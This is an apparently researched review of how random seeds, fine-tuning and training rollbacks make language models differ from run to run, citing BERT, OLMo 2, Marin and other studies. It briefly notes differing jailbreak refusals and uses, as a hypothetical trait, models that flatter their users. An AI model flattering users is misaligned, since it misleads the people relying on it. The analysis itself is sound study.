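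Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples and found many abrupt improvements hidden by the smooth overall curve. Some of these may happen in every run, as the formation of heads for repeated sequences does, so counting them within a single run also would not show whether runs learn different skills.

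For larger models, the evidence is only suggestive. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model. Three runs are too few to show whether such results form two clusters. Nobody has published an estimate of how many skills are near a threshold in a frontier model.

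## Fine-tuning seeds and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Pretraining and fine-tuning each have their own seed, so two finished models can differ because of chance in either stage. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, because every run can start from the same pretrained model. If most of the variation arose in fine-tuning, developers could measure it without repeating pretraining.

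### How the variance divides between the two stages

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured the run-to-run differences from pretraining and fine-tuning separately in BERT models. Google released BERT in 2018 to classify text rather than write it, and the large version has only about 340 million parameters, so the study is dated. But few other experiments have repeated both stages at several sizes. They pretrained ten models at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 50 finished models per size for each task. The main task was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

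For a single question, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and average the five fine-tuning runs of each pretrained model. The variance across all 50 models then has two parts:

total variance = variance of these averages across pretrained models + average variance among the fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model

Suppose half of the 50 models get a question right, so the total variance is 0.25. If five of the pretrained models succeed after every fine-tuning run and the other five never do, all of the variance comes from pretraining. If every pretrained model succeeds in about half of its fine-tuning runs, nearly all of it comes from fine-tuning. Averages of only five runs vary by chance, which inflates the estimate of the pretraining variance, so Zhong and colleagues estimated the excess and subtracted it.

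The table gives their averages over all MNLI questions. Squared bias is the part of the error that isn't due to chance, and the three parts add up to the error rate.

| Model | Layers | Width | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Fine-tuning ÷ pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 4 | 256 | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 2.1 |
| Small | 4 | 512 | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 2.1 |
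| Medium | 8 | 512 | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 2.9 |
| Base | 12 | 768 | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 4.3 |
| Large | 24 | 1,024 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning variance was generally two to eight times pretraining variance across the team's three tasks and two error measures, and it grew with model size. The largest model had less pretraining variance than the next largest, but the order of the smaller sizes depended on the task. Greater accuracy explains some of the drop in pretraining variance, since a model that is always right has no variance. On MNLI, though, larger models still had less pretraining variance when the team compared questions with the same bias.

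The two kinds of variance add up to between 0.050 and 0.054 at every size. Larger models therefore disagreed almost as often as small ones did, but more of the disagreement came from fine-tuning. Two Mini models from different pretraining runs differed on 10.7% of the questions, and two Large ones on 10.1%. The error rate fell from about 26% to 16% as models got larger, so chance accounted for a growing share of the errors, as it did in the Pythia models.

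On these familiar questions, the disagreement was mostly the harmless kind Jordan described. If chance affected each of the 9,815 questions independently, the total score would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, and the team measured 0.2 or 0.3 at every size. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found a similar pattern in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, another older model, with five seeds. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions stayed close to its average of 85%, but two runs typically answered about 5% of the questions differently.

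Comparing two single models question by question is therefore risky. One Large model did worse than one Base model on 4.5% of the MNLI questions, but two Base models with different fine-tuning seeds differed on about 8%. Zhong and colleagues needed many seeds to show that the Mini models were really better than the Large ones on at least 4% of the questions.

The study doesn't explain why fine-tuning variance grew with model size, but unstable training is one possibility. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for Base and 2.24 for Large. He estimated that with an unlimited supply of similar questions, the standard deviations would be 0.21 and 2.08 points, so some of the Large runs really were worse than others.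 But bad runs can't explain much of the growth on MNLI, because the Large models' overall scores varied no more than the Mini models' did.

### One hundred models with nearly the same score

Models that perform almost identically on an ordinary test can behave differently on unfamiliar sentences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the new final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar questions, and two models chose the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

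The team then used HANS, a test that catches models relying on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that does this would wrongly conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with the subject and object swapped in this way, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, averaging 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would score 50%, so the shortcut misled most of the models, and even the best one was far from reliable.

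Luck on individual sentences can't explain such a spread, just as it couldn't for the unstable grammar tests at three billion parameters. The models must have differed in how strongly they relied on the shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the 100 models fell into two groups in separate valleys of the loss. One group made some use of grammar, while the other treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words.

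The spread was tiny on some other sentences because every model failed. For example, given a passive sentence such as "The senators were helped by the managers", the models had to reject "The senators helped the managers" as a conclusion, and none got more than 4% of these cases right.

### Why the training data leave the choice to chance

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on familiar data. A rule based on grammar and a rule based on shared words give the same answer to most MNLI questions, so which one a model learns can depend on chance. The same was true of the two rules for turning statements into questions. McCoy and colleagues gave much the same explanation.

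D'Amour's team distinguishes underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the score on familiar data. For instance, doctors sometimes draw in ink around a suspicious mole, so a model can diagnose skin cancer in photographs more accurately by looking for the ink. Training then favours the shortcut, and every run should learn it. Repeating the training helps to tell the two problems apart, since underspecification makes runs fail differently. The test isn't conclusive, because runs can also share a mistake for other reasons, such as a shared starting point. The 100 BERT models that failed on passive sentences all started from the same pretrained model.

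McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining as well would make the models vary even more. D'Amour's team fine-tuned five BERT-Large models, which differed only in their pretraining seed, 20 times each on MNLI. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on familiar questions. Their scores varied much more on HANS and on most of the other stress tests, which added misspellings, irrelevant phrases or other complications.

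A model's score on familiar questions barely predicted its result on HANS, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Results on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated with one another, so a run that handled misspellings well could still rely on the word-overlap shortcut. Training several models and keeping the one with the best score on familiar questions therefore does little to select for good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

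The experiment also gives a rough split between the two stages. For each test, the team reports an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretrained models with the variation among fine-tuning runs of the same one. With 20 fine-tuning runs per pretrained model,

pretraining variance ÷ fine-tuning variance ≈ (F − 1) / 20

The F statistic for HANS is 4.95, which implies that fine-tuning variance was about five times pretraining variance, within the range that Zhong and colleagues found for single questions. For one of the two sets of misspelled sentences, the F statistic was 25.1, which implies that pretraining variance was about 1.2 times fine-tuning variance. These ratios are imprecise because they come from only five pretrained models, but they suggest that repeating only the fine-tuning can miss half or more of the variation on some unfamiliar inputs.

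Pretraining seeds also affected how much the models relied on stereotypes. Before any fine-tuning, the five BERT-Large models differed by up to 3.35 points on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. In newer models, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that differences in refusals between pretraining runs on the same data persisted from 150 million to 1 billion parameters.

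More varied training data could rule out some of the competing solutions, as McCoy and colleagues suggested. A model trained on trillions of words has probably learned that visiting someone isn't the same as being visited. But its training data won't determine how it behaves on some other inputs, and those cases are harder to find because a test has to target them specifically.

### Three seeds at 35 billion parameters

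Repeated fine-tuning of larger models is still rare. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three fine-tuning seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, attributes this to cost. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes one of the largest published cases, a model trained to reason in Greek. The model has about 35 billion parameters and uses about four billion of them for each token. The team froze the original weights and trained small added matrices, a common way to save memory.

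The three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same Greek test. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and the 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the team had measured.

Most of the second run's drop came from logic, one of the test's three subjects, where it scored 35.6 instead of about 55. The logic questions required the model to say whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The paper attributes the swings in logic scores to changes in the model's default answer. With one new seed, the model recognised only 17.3% of true statements, down from 84.7%, because it answered "unknown" instead. The same run also omitted the requested answer line from 41% of its responses. It may therefore have reasoned about as well as the others but lost marks because of how it answered.

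Other behaviour barely differed between the three models. All of them reasoned in Greek, with typical reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. Underspecification may explain this contrast, since the training examples all demonstrated reasoning in Greek but may have shown much less about what to answer when in doubt.

Three runs show that a large drop can happen, but not how often. One bad run in three is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%, and the true standard deviation could be from 2.3 to 27.7 points. According to the paper, reliably detecting a 3.2-point improvement would take about 40 seeds for each recipe. The runs also don't show that larger models are less stable, because the team did not repeat the experiment on a small model. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that was unusually sensitive to rounding in Xin's experiments.

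In much smaller models, an effect can have a consistent direction across seeds but vary in size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but a one-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

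### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has an extra source of randomness, because the model generates its own attempts at each task and learns from the ones that succeed. Two runs may find different solutions early on and then train on different kinds of attempts. Most published studies that repeat this training use three seeds and start from the same model, so they measure only the variation from this last stage of training.

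Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to write programs, with three seeds for each of three reward schemes. The larger model is unusually large for a study that repeats training runs. The standard deviation of the overall score was roughly 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller model and at most about 0.5 for the larger one. The team attributes the difference to size, but the two models also came from different developers and had different earlier training.

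*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a smaller difference between models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It used three seeds and two training methods. The standard deviations across seeds on mathematics tests were 0.46 and 0.60 points for the smaller model and 0.44 and 0.40 for the larger. Three runs are too few for either study to establish whether variation between seeds changes with model size.

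The starting model may matter more. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, starting from two versions that had been fine-tuned differently. Over three seeds each, the standard deviation was 0.19 points for one version and 1.08 for the other. If both versions were equally stable, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 6% of the time. *DAGent* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter research agent with three seeds and reports standard deviations below 1.6 points.

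Runs don't always differ more on unfamiliar benchmarks than on familiar ones. In *WinDOM* (2026), three seeds of a small model that locates items on a computer screen differed by up to 0.9 points on the familiar test, and by 0.6 and 0.4 on two outside benchmarks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three near-repeats of an eight-billion-parameter agent, one of which used a different learning rate. Scores on unfamiliar benchmarks varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points, but these benchmarks had only 50 to 127 tasks, and the paper attributes most of the variation to sampling noise in the evaluation. Runs should differ on a new benchmark only if it contains questions on which equally successful solutions give different answers. Even in HANS, the 100 BERT models' scores varied widely on only one of the six main categories of sentences.

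Particular behaviours can vary much more than overall scores. Under one of Zheng and colleagues' reward schemes, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter model's overall score but 3.3 for the share of hard problems on which its program gave a wrong answer or crashed. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's decisions depend on its written reasoning. Three runs with the same reward for accuracy gave results of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a researcher with only one run could have confidently reported a positive or a negative result.

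The best evidence at a larger size comes from Sahu and Pandey (2026), *Teach it to stop, not just to click*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent, which operates websites from screenshots, to correct specific mistakes, in some cases by combining reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model's corrections. Across five seeds, the trained agent stopped after finishing an order in 97% of the relevant situations, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Its success rates at clicking a particular filter on a job site varied much more: 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

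Sahu and Pandey trained the agent ten times on the hardest task for which they analysed the variance. About three runs in ten failed, and the results seemed to form two clusters, although a pattern at least this uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The training seed explained at most 10% of the variance on any task they analysed. On the hardest one, the training examples a run happened to receive explained 48%, and most of the rest remained even when the data and the seed were the same.

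## Large runs that were restarted or branched

*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that full reruns are too expensive at large scale. The public evidence on pretraining above seven billion parameters therefore comes mostly from branches, which replay part of a run from a checkpoint. Engineers usually go back to a checkpoint to rescue a run, so these replays often lack the controls of a planned experiment.

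### The same text in a different state

The best-known case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained in 2022. Its loss spiked at irregular intervals, roughly 20 times according to *COPUS* (2026). *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the PaLM team responded by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipping 200 to 500 batches. These covered the text processed just before and during the spike. The spike did not return, and the skipped batches did no harm when the team later gave them to the model.

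Each spike in PaLM's training seems to have required particular batches to arrive while the model was in a particular state (its weights and the optimizer's running averages). Neither was enough alone, since the same text did not cause a spike when it was used again, and different text avoided the spike. A rerun with a new data order would have paired batches and states differently, so its spikes would probably have come at other points.

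The PaLM account lacks a control in which the same batches are replayed from the same checkpoint. If that replay had also gone smoothly, skipping the text might have been unnecessary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) comes close to providing this control. It documents six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Pretraining it took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 240 times as many as one of the seven-billion-parameter reruns but less than 1/200 as many as the largest known run.

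Near step 199,555 of the first training phase, this model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and the model passed the same steps without spiking, as did four later attempts that resumed at step 199,500. If all eleven attempts that got this far had been equally likely to spike, all five spikes would fall among the first six only about 1% of the time.

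The report calls these attempts replays and mentions no change to the data or settings, so the successful ones probably differed from the failures only through rounding. Rounding differences had little time to grow in 40 steps, and the spike nearly always came back. After 3,500 steps, the differences were apparently large enough to prevent it.

Spikes returned about 300 steps later and again near step 200,520. There, the run resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint before engineers went back another 500 steps and got past that point. The model had apparently entered an unstable stretch, in which chance affected when a spike came more than whether one came. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, saw something similar in models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained at high learning rates to provoke instability.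 They found that skipping the batches that triggered a spike only delayed the next one.

Repetitive text can trigger spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two very early spikes to sequences with hardly any variety, such as one token repeated throughout. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also found repetitive text behind many of the spikes in its OLMo models. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the same text could trigger a spike in one data order and not after reshuffling, or in a larger model and not in a smaller one. Removing this text made spikes rarer but didn't eliminate them, so it seems to make spikes more likely without guaranteeing them.

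### Whether larger runs are less stable

Molybog and colleagues trained four models at Meta. The models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters had no explosive spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate trouble, and the 546-billion-parameter model had many spikes. The largest model also had more than three times as many layers as the smallest and used batches 32 times as large. The team suspects that depth and large batches make the Adam optimizer more likely to take big steps in useless directions.

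The six models in *K2-Horizon* allow a closer comparison. The team scored each step by how far the loss lay above its recent level:

z = (loss − running median) / (1.4826 × median distance from the running median)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5. The table's spike counts include both the run that led to the final model and the branches that the team abandoned. A rollback is a return to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

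| Parameters | Steps | Spikes in the kept run | Spikes on abandoned branches | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts), first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 13.8 |
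| 375 billion (mixture of experts), second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 4.6 |

The largest model needed rollbacks most often, but among the others, rollback frequency did not follow size. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained on identical batches at every step, so the training data can't explain why the smaller one had four times as many spikes in its kept run and 43 rollbacks against 13. The difference might come from the smaller model's learning rate, which was twice as high, or from chance, since the team trained each model only once.

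The learning rate also seems to affect when spikes occur. In the 0.9-billion run, whose learning rate fell steadily, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the other runs, which held the learning rate at its peak, 43% to 67% came in that period. *K2-V2* (2025), on the same institute's previous model, also reports that most spikes came early under a falling learning rate. This fits the small-model experiments in which disturbances mattered less once the learning rate had fallen.

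The rollbacks had little visible effect on the final loss curves. Four of the models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves, excluding the steps that were rolled back, nearly coincided after rescaling. Bergsma and colleagues had found the same at smaller sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the common curve despite 43 rollbacks.

A change in training recipe can affect stability more than model size does. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, describe a 104-billion-parameter prototype that made a little progress after each restart and then diverged again. Its successor, BLOOM, was larger, at 176 billion parameters, but had only one loss spike and recovered from it in 200 steps. Before training BLOOM, the developers cleaned the data, changed the number format and added a normalisation step.

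### Marin's change of architecture

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has published an unusually full account of how it rescued its 32-billion-parameter run. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the run began on spare processors that Google could reclaim at any time and moved to dedicated ones when spare capacity ran short. The team changed the batch size twice during the run to suit the available hardware.

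The run had many more loss spikes than the team had seen with 8 billion parameters, or in trial runs with 22 billion and 70 billion. The loss recovered quickly each time, and outside experts disagreed about whether the spikes mattered. At about step 56,400, the team cut the maximum size of the gradient, which is used to calculate each adjustment of the weights, to a fifth of its earlier value. At about step 72,200, it also limited the size of the adjustments, and it later had the software skip unusually large ones. At best, these measures made the spikes less severe. The team also accidentally switched off the limit on adjustments for several thousand steps, which may have made the next problem worse.

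Shortly before step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not fully recover. Marin tried skipping the step that had triggered the spike, but this did not help. Rebuilding the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint stopped the spikes for a few thousand steps, but then they returned. Switching to a different optimizer, Muon, looked promising until the loss began to rise.

The team then returned to the checkpoint at step 80,000 and added QK-Norm, which stops the numbers that control attention from growing too large. The team also restarted the learning rate from a low value. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

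Runs continued from nearly the same state ended very differently after deliberate changes, which is evidence of causal dependence in Beatty's sense. The team tried each change only once and had little time to tune Muon. Luck is still unlikely to explain QK-Norm's success, because the model had spiked many times over 2.7 trillion tokens before the change and then trained for another 2.7 trillion without a spike.

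Marin also trained the final stage twice, both times from step 160,000. The first attempt used a weak shuffling method, which probably let related documents bunch together. Near step 190,000, its training loss moved to a new level while its loss on held-out text stayed the same. The data also accidentally included GSM8k test questions in a different format from the standard test. The team believes this made the model worse at the standard version.

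The second attempt used a better shuffle and cleaner maths data, and later added more code. The average score on 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA changed by 0.3 points or less, while GSM8k rose by 14 points and HumanEval by 13. The team changed several things at once, so this comparison measures the effect of its decisions on the last sixth of training, not run-to-run variance.

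### Repeating the last stage in a new order

Ai2 came closer to a true rerun with OLMo 2. After the first stage of training, it trained the seven-billion-parameter model three times on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. It then averaged the three sets of weights to make the final model. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, it averaged four branches, three trained on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion.

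The spread among these branches would be valuable evidence, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports scores only for the best single branch and the averaged model, for six data mixtures at seven billion parameters. The averaged model always beat the best branch on a group of multiple-choice tests, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. It also usually matched or beat the best branch on a sample of 200 GSM8k questions, but with one mixture it scored 43.0 against the best branch's 60.5, or 35 fewer correct answers. The choice of questions alone can't explain a gap that large. Perhaps one branch was much better at maths than the other two, or perhaps averaging itself lowered the score.

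Averaging the weights of the OLMo 2 branches generally worked, so the branches must have stayed close together rather than ending in separate valleys of the loss. This agrees with the image-classifier experiments, in which late disturbances had little effect. Averaging also makes the finished model depend less on any one data order. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) extends the practice by averaging several checkpoints within each branch and then averaging across branches.

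Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used the same stage to measure the effect of individual documents. They started from Ai2's checkpoint for the one-billion-parameter model and repeated the last 50 billion tokens in the original order, but swapped in 7,814 documents of their own, some several times. The new text made up 0.135% of the tokens. They chose each document from a matched pair by coin flip, and compared the resulting model with the one from Ai2's released run.

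Training on an unfamiliar document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, relative to the partner document that the model was not trained on. Documents used in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Of the average effect that remained at that point, 89% survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The document swap also made scientific papers that the model had never been trained on more probable, by an even larger amount, presumably because many of the inserted documents were papers too. The swap changed about one token in 740 and had a small but measurable effect on the finished model.

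### Reproducing large failures in small models

Developers could avoid some rescues by finding the causes of failure in advance. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised the learning rate in small models and reproduced two problems that researchers had first met in large ones. In one, the scores that control attention grow until each token draws on only one other. In the other, which appeared in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, the scores behind the model's predictions drift to extreme values late in training. The remedies used in large models also worked in small ones, where QK-Norm fixed the attention scores and a small penalty on extreme outputs fixed the drift.

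The team also predicted a training failure. It recorded the largest attention score at several model sizes and learning rates, and noticed that every run whose score passed about 10,000 diverged. Extending the trend suggested that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01 without QK-Norm. When the team trained that model, it diverged, and its largest attention score was close to the predicted value.

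This helps explain the Marin run. A model can train smoothly at its normal learning rate while close to failure, so the smooth trial runs were falsely reassuring. Testing small models at much higher learning rates might have given a warning, although temporary spikes are harder to predict than the slow divergence that Wortsman and colleagues studied.

Small models can also reproduce sudden loss spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes them in a model with 187 million parameters. Adam scales each adjustment using a running average of past squared gradients, and if that average lags behind, the next adjustment can be too large. Making the average respond faster reduced the number of spikes. But Meta's 546-billion-parameter run and the 375-billion-parameter run both had many spikes even though they already used a faster average than the default. A fix that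 works in a small model may therefore remove only one of the causes of spikes in a large one.

Some failures also appear too late for a short test to catch. Chen and colleagues trained small models far beyond the usual length and found that some trained normally for most of the run and then got permanently worse. Rounding error in the output layer caused the failure, and computing that layer at higher numerical precision prevented it.

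A developer can use these experiments to learn which kinds of failure to expect and how to make them less likely, but not to predict which batch will set off a spike in a particular large run or which of many possible models the run will produce.

### How little of a run a branch repeats

Most of the replays described here cover a small part of training, so they miss whatever chance had settled before the branching point.

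| Replay | Part of the run repeated | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM restarts | About 100 steps before each spike | Some batches skipped |
| 375-billion-parameter model, deepest rollback | 4,217 of 450,000 steps (0.9%) | Probably only rounding |
| OLMo 2, one billion parameters | 50 billion of 4.05 trillion tokens (1.2%) | A few thousand documents |
| OLMo 2, seven billion parameters | 50 billion of 3.95 trillion tokens (1.3%) | Data order |
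| Marin, second final stage | 32,000 of 192,000 steps (17%) | Data and shuffling |
| Marin, QK-Norm | 112,000 of 192,000 steps (58%) | Architecture and learning rate |

None of these replays starts from the beginning of training, when small networks are most sensitive. In Xin's small models, late changes in rounding mattered far less than early ones. If large models behave the same way, two OLMo 2 branches that share nearly 99% of their training should be much more alike than two complete runs. Any behavior the model learned early, such as relying on a shortcut, would probably appear in every branch, so finding it in all of them would not show whether a new run would learn it too.

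Disagreement between late branches is more useful than agreement. If reordering the last 1% of the data changes how a model behaves, complete reruns should normally differ at least as much. Publishing the scores of every OLMo 2 branch would therefore give a rough minimum for run-to-run variance in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Engineers as a source of contingency

Researchers usually don't intervene in small reruns. The two 410-million-parameter Pythia runs that went wrong stayed in the collection unchanged, whereas engineers on an expensive run would have gone back to an earlier checkpoint. In the first phase of the 375-billion-parameter run, 69% of the spikes were on abandoned branches, although this figure counts repeated failures at the same step separately. The loss curve that Molybog and colleagues published for Meta's largest model also leaves out the spikes that forced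 engineers to skip batches. Finished large models should therefore show fewer obvious failures than unattended small ones, even if their training is less stable.

This protection covers only what engineers monitor. The monitor in *K2-Horizon* reads the training loss every 30 minutes and restarts the run if the loss has stayed too high for ten steps in a row. It does not test what the model can do. At one checkpoint late in the training of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by about 28 points and the GSM8K score fell by about 15, with no spike in the loss. Both recovered by the next checkpoint. The same monitoring could also miss a lasting change in some untested behaviour.

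Human judgement also adds differences, because teams respond to the same kind of problem in different ways. PaLM's engineers skipped batches, while Meta's OPT engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting. The *K2-V2* team rolled back only for long-lasting spikes. For the model's 375-billion-parameter successor, the team deliberately let the software keep retrying from the same checkpoint until an engineer noticed and decided how far to go back.

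Such decisions can make the effects of a brief accident permanent. The Marin team had considered QK-Norm at the outset and decided against it. If the loss had recovered from the bad spike near step 80,000, the team might well have kept the original architecture to the end. A rerun with a new seed could have produced a model with a different architecture as well as different weights. Unattended reruns with fixed settings don't capture this kind of variation. To measure it, a developer would have to give the same plan to several teams and let each respond to the problems in its own run.

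## What small reruns can support about one unrepeated run

An argument from small reruns to a large model needs two premises. The first is about the small runs, for example that all ten models trained on the same text flatter their users. The second is that the large run resembles the small ones in whatever makes a model flatter people. Training more small models strengthens only the first premise. Supporting the second requires results from several model sizes or some understanding of what causes the trait.

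Many papers don't state the second premise, that run-to-run differences measured on one model apply to others, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* does. Its 7.7-point range came from one configuration in one model family, and the paper describes applying that figure to other families as an assumption rather than a measurement. It says that only the general lesson, that differences between single runs are unreliable, can be expected to carry over.

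Some conclusions depend on the second premise much more than others. The table ranks five of them, from the best supported to the weakest.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the small runs |
|---|---|
| This data does not always produce the trait at the tested size | Nothing |
| The trait appears whatever the seed | The same result at several sizes, and no reversal beyond the largest of them |
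| Large runs vary by a certain amount | A trend in the spread that continues up to the large size |
| This run had a certain chance of showing the trait | A choice of which other runs to compare it with |
| This run has the trait for a certain reason | Evidence from the run itself |

### Counting runs

A single run that lacks a trait refutes the claim that a given dataset always produces it, provided that the measurement is sound and the run followed the same recipe as the others. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers at 410 million parameters, which shows that their recipe does not always train smoothly at that size. Such a refutation applies only to the size tested, so a skill that a third of small runs fail to learn might still appear in every large run.

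Evidence that a trait always appears builds up slowly. Suppose that a fraction p of all possible runs would lack the trait. The chance that n independent runs all show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every run shows a trait, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of reruns that would lack it is 63% for three runs, 26% for ten and 6% for fifty. A developer who sees the trait in three runs out of three therefore can't rule out that most reruns would lack it. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 runs that all show the trait.

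Only independent runs count towards n. All 100 fine-tuned BERT models failed on passive sentences, so the upper bound on the share of fine-tuning seeds that would avoid the failure is below 3%. But all 100 started from the same pretrained model, so for pretraining seeds n is 1 and the upper bound is 95%.

Runs at different sizes raise a similar problem. If ten runs at each of five sizes all show a trait, the 6% bound for fifty runs holds only if the failure rate is the same at every size. Otherwise each size has its own bound of 26%. The extra sizes do provide some evidence for the second premise, because a trait that persists through a thirtyfold increase in parameters is less likely to disappear at the next larger size.

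Counting also leaves out how clear each result is. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 520 million parameters and compared different numbers of passes through a limited set of data. Eight passes gave a lower loss than sixteen with all six seeds in one experiment and with six new seeds in another. Judging by the count alone, up to 22% of reruns could still favor sixteen passes. But the gap in loss was between 0.489 and 0.539 for all twelve seeds, and its average was about 30 times its standard deviation. Ordinary variation could not reverse a gap like that, so a reversal would require some rare breakdown that did not occur with any of the twelve seeds.

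In the first experiment, eight passes also beat four with all six seeds, but the gap ranged from 0.006 to 0.121 and averaged only 1.8 times its standard deviation. If such gaps follow a normal distribution, about 4% of reruns would favour four passes. This result is therefore far less reliable than the other comparison, even though that one also had the same winner with all six seeds.

With three seeds, the evidence for an effect has to come almost entirely from its size. If a change to the recipe made no difference, all three results would still have the same sign a quarter of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a short stage of training on synthetic data, before ordinary pretraining, improves a three-billion-parameter model. The effect on each category of downstream task had the same sign in all three seeds, and the gains on HellaSwag and LAMBADA were large each time, so those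 gains are believable. On the BLiMP grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the team draws no firm conclusion from it.

Repeating a comparison under several conditions also helps. When Hu and colleagues raised one setting of their training method from 1 to 32, the loss got worse with all three seeds at each of three training lengths. Nine results in the same direction would be very unlikely by luck, although runs that share a seed may not be fully independent. Raising the setting only to 8 helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

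### Comparing the spread at two sizes

Estimating how much runs vary takes more runs than estimating their average. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.5 to 6 times the measured value, and with ten seeds, from 0.7 to 1.8 times. These figures assume that the results roughly follow a normal distribution. If the results are bimodal, a small sample can be badly misleading. For example, if half of all runs learn a skill, there is a one in four chance that three runs will either all learn it or all fail to, making it seem that the seed hardly matters.

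To test whether variance shrinks with scale, researchers must compare standard deviations estimated at two model sizes. With ten seeds at each size, the estimates must differ by a factor of about two before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The true standard deviations would have to differ by a factor of about 2.7 to give a four-in-five chance of observing a gap that wide.

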